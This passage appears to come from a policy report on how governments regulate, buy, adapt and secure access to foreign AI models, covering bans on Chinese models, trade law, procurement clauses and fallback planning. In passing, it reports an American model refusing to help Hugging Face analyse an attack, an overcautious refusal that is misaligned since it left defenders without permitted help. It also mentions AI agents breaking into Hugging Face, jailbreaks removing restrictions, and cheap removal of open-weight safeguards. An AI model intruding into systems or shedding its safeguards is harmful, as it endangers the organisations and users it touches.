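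A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would do little against crime. The House report describes attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026, reportedly carried out with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring American companies such as DoorDash from using the same model would not have stopped the attacks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in remarks reposted by Slashdot, says a ban on freely available weights would be impossible in practice and could raise free speech problems under the US Constitution. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the methods still spread through publications and free software.

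A ban can also weaken defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use an American closed model to analyse the attack, but the model refused because the requests looked like hacking. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, on its own computers, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The essay proposes that all sufficiently capable models, American and Chinese, be required to pass the same safety tests. It cites a letter in which 179 AI companies asked for continued access to open models with "proportionate safeguards", though many of those companies have a commercial interest in cheap models.

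Applying the same tests to foreign and American models is milder than a ban and does not treat nationality as a measure of danger. However, it cannot guarantee that later copies of a model will be safe. The House report estimates that removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars, so any such model, including an American one, could pass its test and circulate without safeguards soon afterward.

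American officials also want to punish copying. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of training their models on vast numbers of answers from American models. Moonshot, one of the six, denies having built Kimi K3 this way. Protecting companies from theft is a legitimate aim, but copying does not make a model unsafe to use. *Regulate, Don't Ban* points out that a wronged company can complain to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe the company's rights. The company would first have to prove its case.

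Narrower rules would pass the proportionality test more easily than a general ban. The committees recommend that contractors not use Chinese models when working for the federal government, and that operators of critical infrastructure avoid them wherever the risk is high. Another of their proposals is an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Warnings are a milder response to propaganda than a ban, provided they tell users how a particular model answers, not merely that it is Chinese.

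The Atlantic Council asks whether a ban would cover a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a version hosted in Europe. Under a rule based on origin, regulators have to decide how much further training makes a model American. A rule based on performance avoids this question. For example, if a power company's agent must resist hijacking, an inspector can test the agent regardless of who trained it.

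Importing states also stand to lose more than the United States from a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one, so a country that banned the Chinese models would have a weaker fallback if the US government again cut off access to American closed models.

### What trade agreements allow

A restriction that is legal under national law may still violate a trade agreement. Some agreements limit when governments can demand source code, the instructions that programmers write. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from requiring access to a company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of sale. A regulator may still demand the code for a specific investigation. The agreement predates today's language models and does not mention model weights, so whether it covers them is debatable.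 Regulators can mostly avoid the problem by testing how a model behaves, which does not require access to its source code.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on services require members to treat similar suppliers from different member countries alike and, in sectors they have agreed to open, to treat foreign suppliers no less favorably than domestic ones. A law that banned only Chinese chatbots would conflict with these rules unless an exception applied. It is less clear how the rules apply to model weights that a developer gives away, because there may be no sale and no continuing service.

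Governments can claim exceptions to WTO trade rules for public morals, public order, privacy and safety, but they have to treat domestic and foreign companies consistently. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals. They ruled against it in part because it had not shown that its restrictions applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. A country that banned DeepSeek for repeating government propaganda would have a similar problem if its own national chatbot also repeated government propaganda.

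The WTO exception for essential security interests gives governments more freedom. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that a state can use the relevant part of the exception only during a war or another emergency in international relations, but the United States maintains that each state judges its own security interests. This dispute has limited practical effect because the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

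US pressure constrains most importing states more than a WTO ruling would. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. That December the US Trade Representative named Mistral among the European companies that could face restrictions if the EU kept enforcing such rules. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, but the administration can still impose tariffs under other trade laws.

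In a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. Its rule on local representatives applies only to foreign suppliers, so an American company might call it discriminatory. The Korean government can answer that its officials can already reach Korean companies and that the rule lets them reach foreign ones too. That is a good legal argument, but South Korea needs American chips to train its national models, and Trump has threatened to withhold chips from countries whose digital rules he considers unfair.

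## Buying, adapting and securing access to foreign systems

A government that would risk tariffs by regulating a foreign developer can still choose what to buy from it and attach conditions to the purchase. Those conditions bind only companies that want the contract.

### Purchasing conditions

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). Truth-seeking means prioritising accuracy and admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means not favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is an image model that changed the race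 or sex of popes and Vikings.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) tells agencies to request from suppliers the rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. For sensitive uses, an agency can also ask for the developer's standing instructions to the model, the kinds of answers its filters block, and the results of bias tests. A supplier that breaks the unbiased AI principles and refuses to correct the problem can lose the contract.

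Agencies can also ask whether any training took place outside the United States, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. Countries that import AI systems could usefully ask the same two questions. A Kenyan ministry, for example, could ask American and Chinese developers what they had changed to comply with their home governments' rules. A small customer might not get an answer, though, and resellers often know less than the developer.

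The evidence is also fairly weak. A March 2026 Lawfare article criticizes the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and requiring little of those that already have contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal purchases, drafted a contract clause for AI and then softened it. The March 2026 draft let the government use a model for any lawful purpose and barred refusals based on the supplier's own policies, much as the Pentagon had demanded of Anthropic. It also banned foreign components. The June version removed the terms on lawful use and refusals and relaxed the ban on foreign components (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). But it required suppliers to "ensure" that their models were unbiased, and companies including Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections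 (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. It requires suppliers to make only "reasonable efforts" to keep answers accurate and objective, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Suppliers must report within seven days any change that makes a model materially more biased or less safe. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may stop using a model at any time. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service from the supplier, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026).

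The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship because companies lose contracts if their models don't fit an agency's definition of truth and neutrality. The order's wording supports this objection. It includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" in its description of DEI, though researchers study and debate both. A model that accurately summarised research on hiring discrimination could satisfy the first principle and still look suspect under the second. A developer that wanted federal contracts might therefore train its model to avoid the subject, and if it sold the same model everywhere, the model would also avoid the subject for customers in Kenya.

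Defenders can reply that every buyer needs some standard, and that the order lets suppliers comply by disclosing their models' ideological judgements. The final GSA clause also dropped most of the disputed language. But a government that picks its own tests can still favour its own views. Under the June draft, it could keep those tests secret until it used the results against a supplier. Another country could reduce this danger by publishing its method and having an independent auditor run the tests. For example, the auditor could ask a model to criticise the governing party and then the opposition, and compare the answers.

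### Country versions of foreign models

A government can use purchasing conditions to reject a model, but if it is a small customer, it can rarely make a developer build a different one. Some developers now offer to adapt their models to particular countries. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains what the company will and will not change.

OpenAI will adapt a model's language and tone and leave out content that local law prohibits. ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, and identify anything OpenAI has added. OpenAI promises that localisation will not change "the substance or balance of facts". A law that required chatbots to deny a massacre would therefore force OpenAI to break that promise or leave the market.

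These promises cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A shorter list of prohibitions applies to every use of its models, including by governments. It rules out persecution, mass surveillance and attempts to erode people's participation in civic life.

OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. It was also working with the Emirati company G42 on a more contentious version for the UAE's government, according to a February report, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). This version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The details were unsettled, so the report is evidence of what the UAE wanted but not of what OpenAI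 agreed to supply.

The public in the UAE would keep using the global version of ChatGPT, which would show a notice when Emirati law blocks an answer. Officials using the government version might not see these notices, because OpenAI has promised them only for consumer products. Chatham House observes that OpenAI promotes its country partnerships as "democratic AI rails", although the first partner, the UAE, is a federation of monarchies.

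### Instructions, further training and filters

OpenAI adapts an existing model to a country through post-training, Albergotti reports, because training a new one for each country would cost too much. Developers and governments can also give a model standing instructions or put a filter around it.

| Change | How it works | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The model reads them before each request | Tone, local customs, which country's law to apply | Weak command of a language |
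| Further training | New examples adjust the model's weights | Dialect, local knowledge, habits of refusal | Leanings that nobody tested for |
| Outside filter | A separate program blocks requests or answers | Clearly illegal content, leaks of personal data | Slant or errors in the answers it lets through |

A Kenyan benefits office using a foreign model could put the current benefit rules in the model's instructions, so staff would only have to replace a document when the rules change. If the model often misunderstands Kiswahili, better instructions will not help much, but further training might. A filter can block an answer that contains another claimant's identity number, but it cannot check whether the model assessed a claim fairly.

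With an open-weight model, the office controls all three. With a closed model, the developer can change the underlying model while the office's instructions stay the same, so the office should repeat its tests after every update.

Users can also get around restrictions. Albergotti notes that jailbreaks can remove them, and that people in countries with strict censorship may switch to open models on their own devices. Adapting a model therefore works better for getting it to apply benefit rules correctly than for hiding information from people who are looking for it.

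### Protection against withdrawal

Even the best-adapted foreign model is useless if the developer's government cuts off access, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Storing data at home does not prevent this. OpenAI lets business customers choose the region where their content is stored, which can help them comply with privacy law. But OpenAI still runs the model, so customers lose the service if OpenAI has to stop providing it.

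Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback that runs at home.

| Protection | If the developer fails or ends the product | If the developer's government orders a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Data at home, model run by the developer | No help | No help |
| Second supplier from the same country | Helps | Helps only if the order leaves that supplier out |
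| Second supplier from the other producer state | Helps | Helps |
| Stored open-weight model, with computers to run it | Helps | Helps |

Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading developers commercially fragile because they depend on investors' confidence. If that confidence fell, a developer might close, or a new owner might take it over and change its plans.

In June 2026 a second American supplier would have been enough to protect most customers, because the order named only Anthropic. A Chinese supplier would protect against a wider American order, but some countries, such as the UAE, have largely given up that option.

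The fallback should be a lawfully obtained copy of the model's weights on the country's own computers, because a website that distributes models can close as suddenly as a service can. Staff also need to practise switching to it. A hospital could run on its fallback for a day every few months, as it would test an emergency generator. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

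### What a fallback is worth

Suppose that an interruption would cost a health service $40 million without a fallback and $10 million with one. The fallback costs $4 million a year. It saves $30 million each time the supply fails, so it pays for itself if

yearly chance of interruption × $30 million > $4 million

which means a yearly chance above about 13%, or one interruption every seven and a half years. The threshold changes considerably with the assumptions.

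| Assumption | Fallback pays if the yearly chance exceeds |
|---|---|
| As above | 13% |
| An interruption without a fallback costs $80 million | 6% |
| Two health services share the cost of the fallback equally | 7% |
| The fallback fails half the time | 27% |

The last row shows the reason to practise. The arrangement in the row above it has a drawback, because one order could cut off both health services at once, and the shared computers might then be too slow for either.

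Nobody knows the yearly chance of an interruption, and a single worldwide withdrawal by government order is too little evidence to tell whether it is 5% or 25%. The damage is also uncertain. It would be greater if a cut-off were longer or broader than the one in June 2026, and it grows as a health service relies on AI for more of its work.

The calculation also leaves out harm to patients unless someone puts a price on it. It treats a guaranteed cost of $4 million a year as equivalent to a 10% yearly chance of losing $40 million, but a health service that could not survive the larger loss should pay more to avoid it. A fallback is useful even if the supply never fails, because it can process records too confidential to send abroad and gives the health service a credible alternative when a supplier raises its prices.

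### Guarantees and joint bargaining

A fallback limits the damage if access is interrupted, and a guarantee may make an interruption less likely. A developer can promise its customers notice and help with moving to another system, but it cannot promise continued access if its own government restricts it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want importing states to negotiate with the producer state, as they do over energy and defence supplies. They suggest asking for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access ends anyway.

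Such promises are only partly credible. Europe reached the same conclusion about promises over GPS when it built Galileo. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to oppose cut-offs, but this incentive did not prevent the June order.

A government with a guarantee may also be tempted to drop its fallback. If a guarantee cut the health service's yearly risk from 20% to 10%, the fallback would no longer pay for itself. But if the health service dropped it and the producer state then broke its promise, the interruption would cost the full $40 million.

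Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve real choice by acting together, though none can match American or Chinese AI alone. If ten countries each provided 2% of a developer's revenue, together they would provide 20%, which the developer would find much harder to ignore. Keeping the group together would be difficult, because the United States exempted selected organisations from its June order and could offer one member an exemption in return for leaving.

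### American export packages

The United States now promotes AI abroad in packages through the American AI Exports Program. Each package comes from a consortium of companies that together supply chips, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. The program aims partly to reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI, according to a Federal Register notice.

The lead company must be incorporated in the United States and free from control by "countries of concern", the South China Morning Post reports. Foreign companies may join within limits, according to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says approved packages may receive diplomatic promotion, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing.

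*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that the programme had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as officials expected. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The programme's name now uses "SI", for superintelligence, instead of "AI".

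The Department of Commerce calls these 33 packages a "menu" for foreign buyers. Companies can also form a consortium for a single deal, which then has to cover only the layers that the deal requires. An importing state may prefer this because a full package, though convenient, puts every layer within reach of the same government. A country that bought only American chips could run a model of its choice on them, if the terms of sale allowed it.

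Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, official approval would add little for the buyer. The promotion, licensing priority and financing all go to the sellers, and none of them guarantees continued supply.

Buyers are also subject to American export rules, which can change after they sign a contract. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips for data centres abroad and required licences for five more countries. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise buyers to insist on enforceable guarantees of continued supply and the right to buy a fallback. A buyer could also ask for the right to keep running chips and models already on its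 territory if exports stop.
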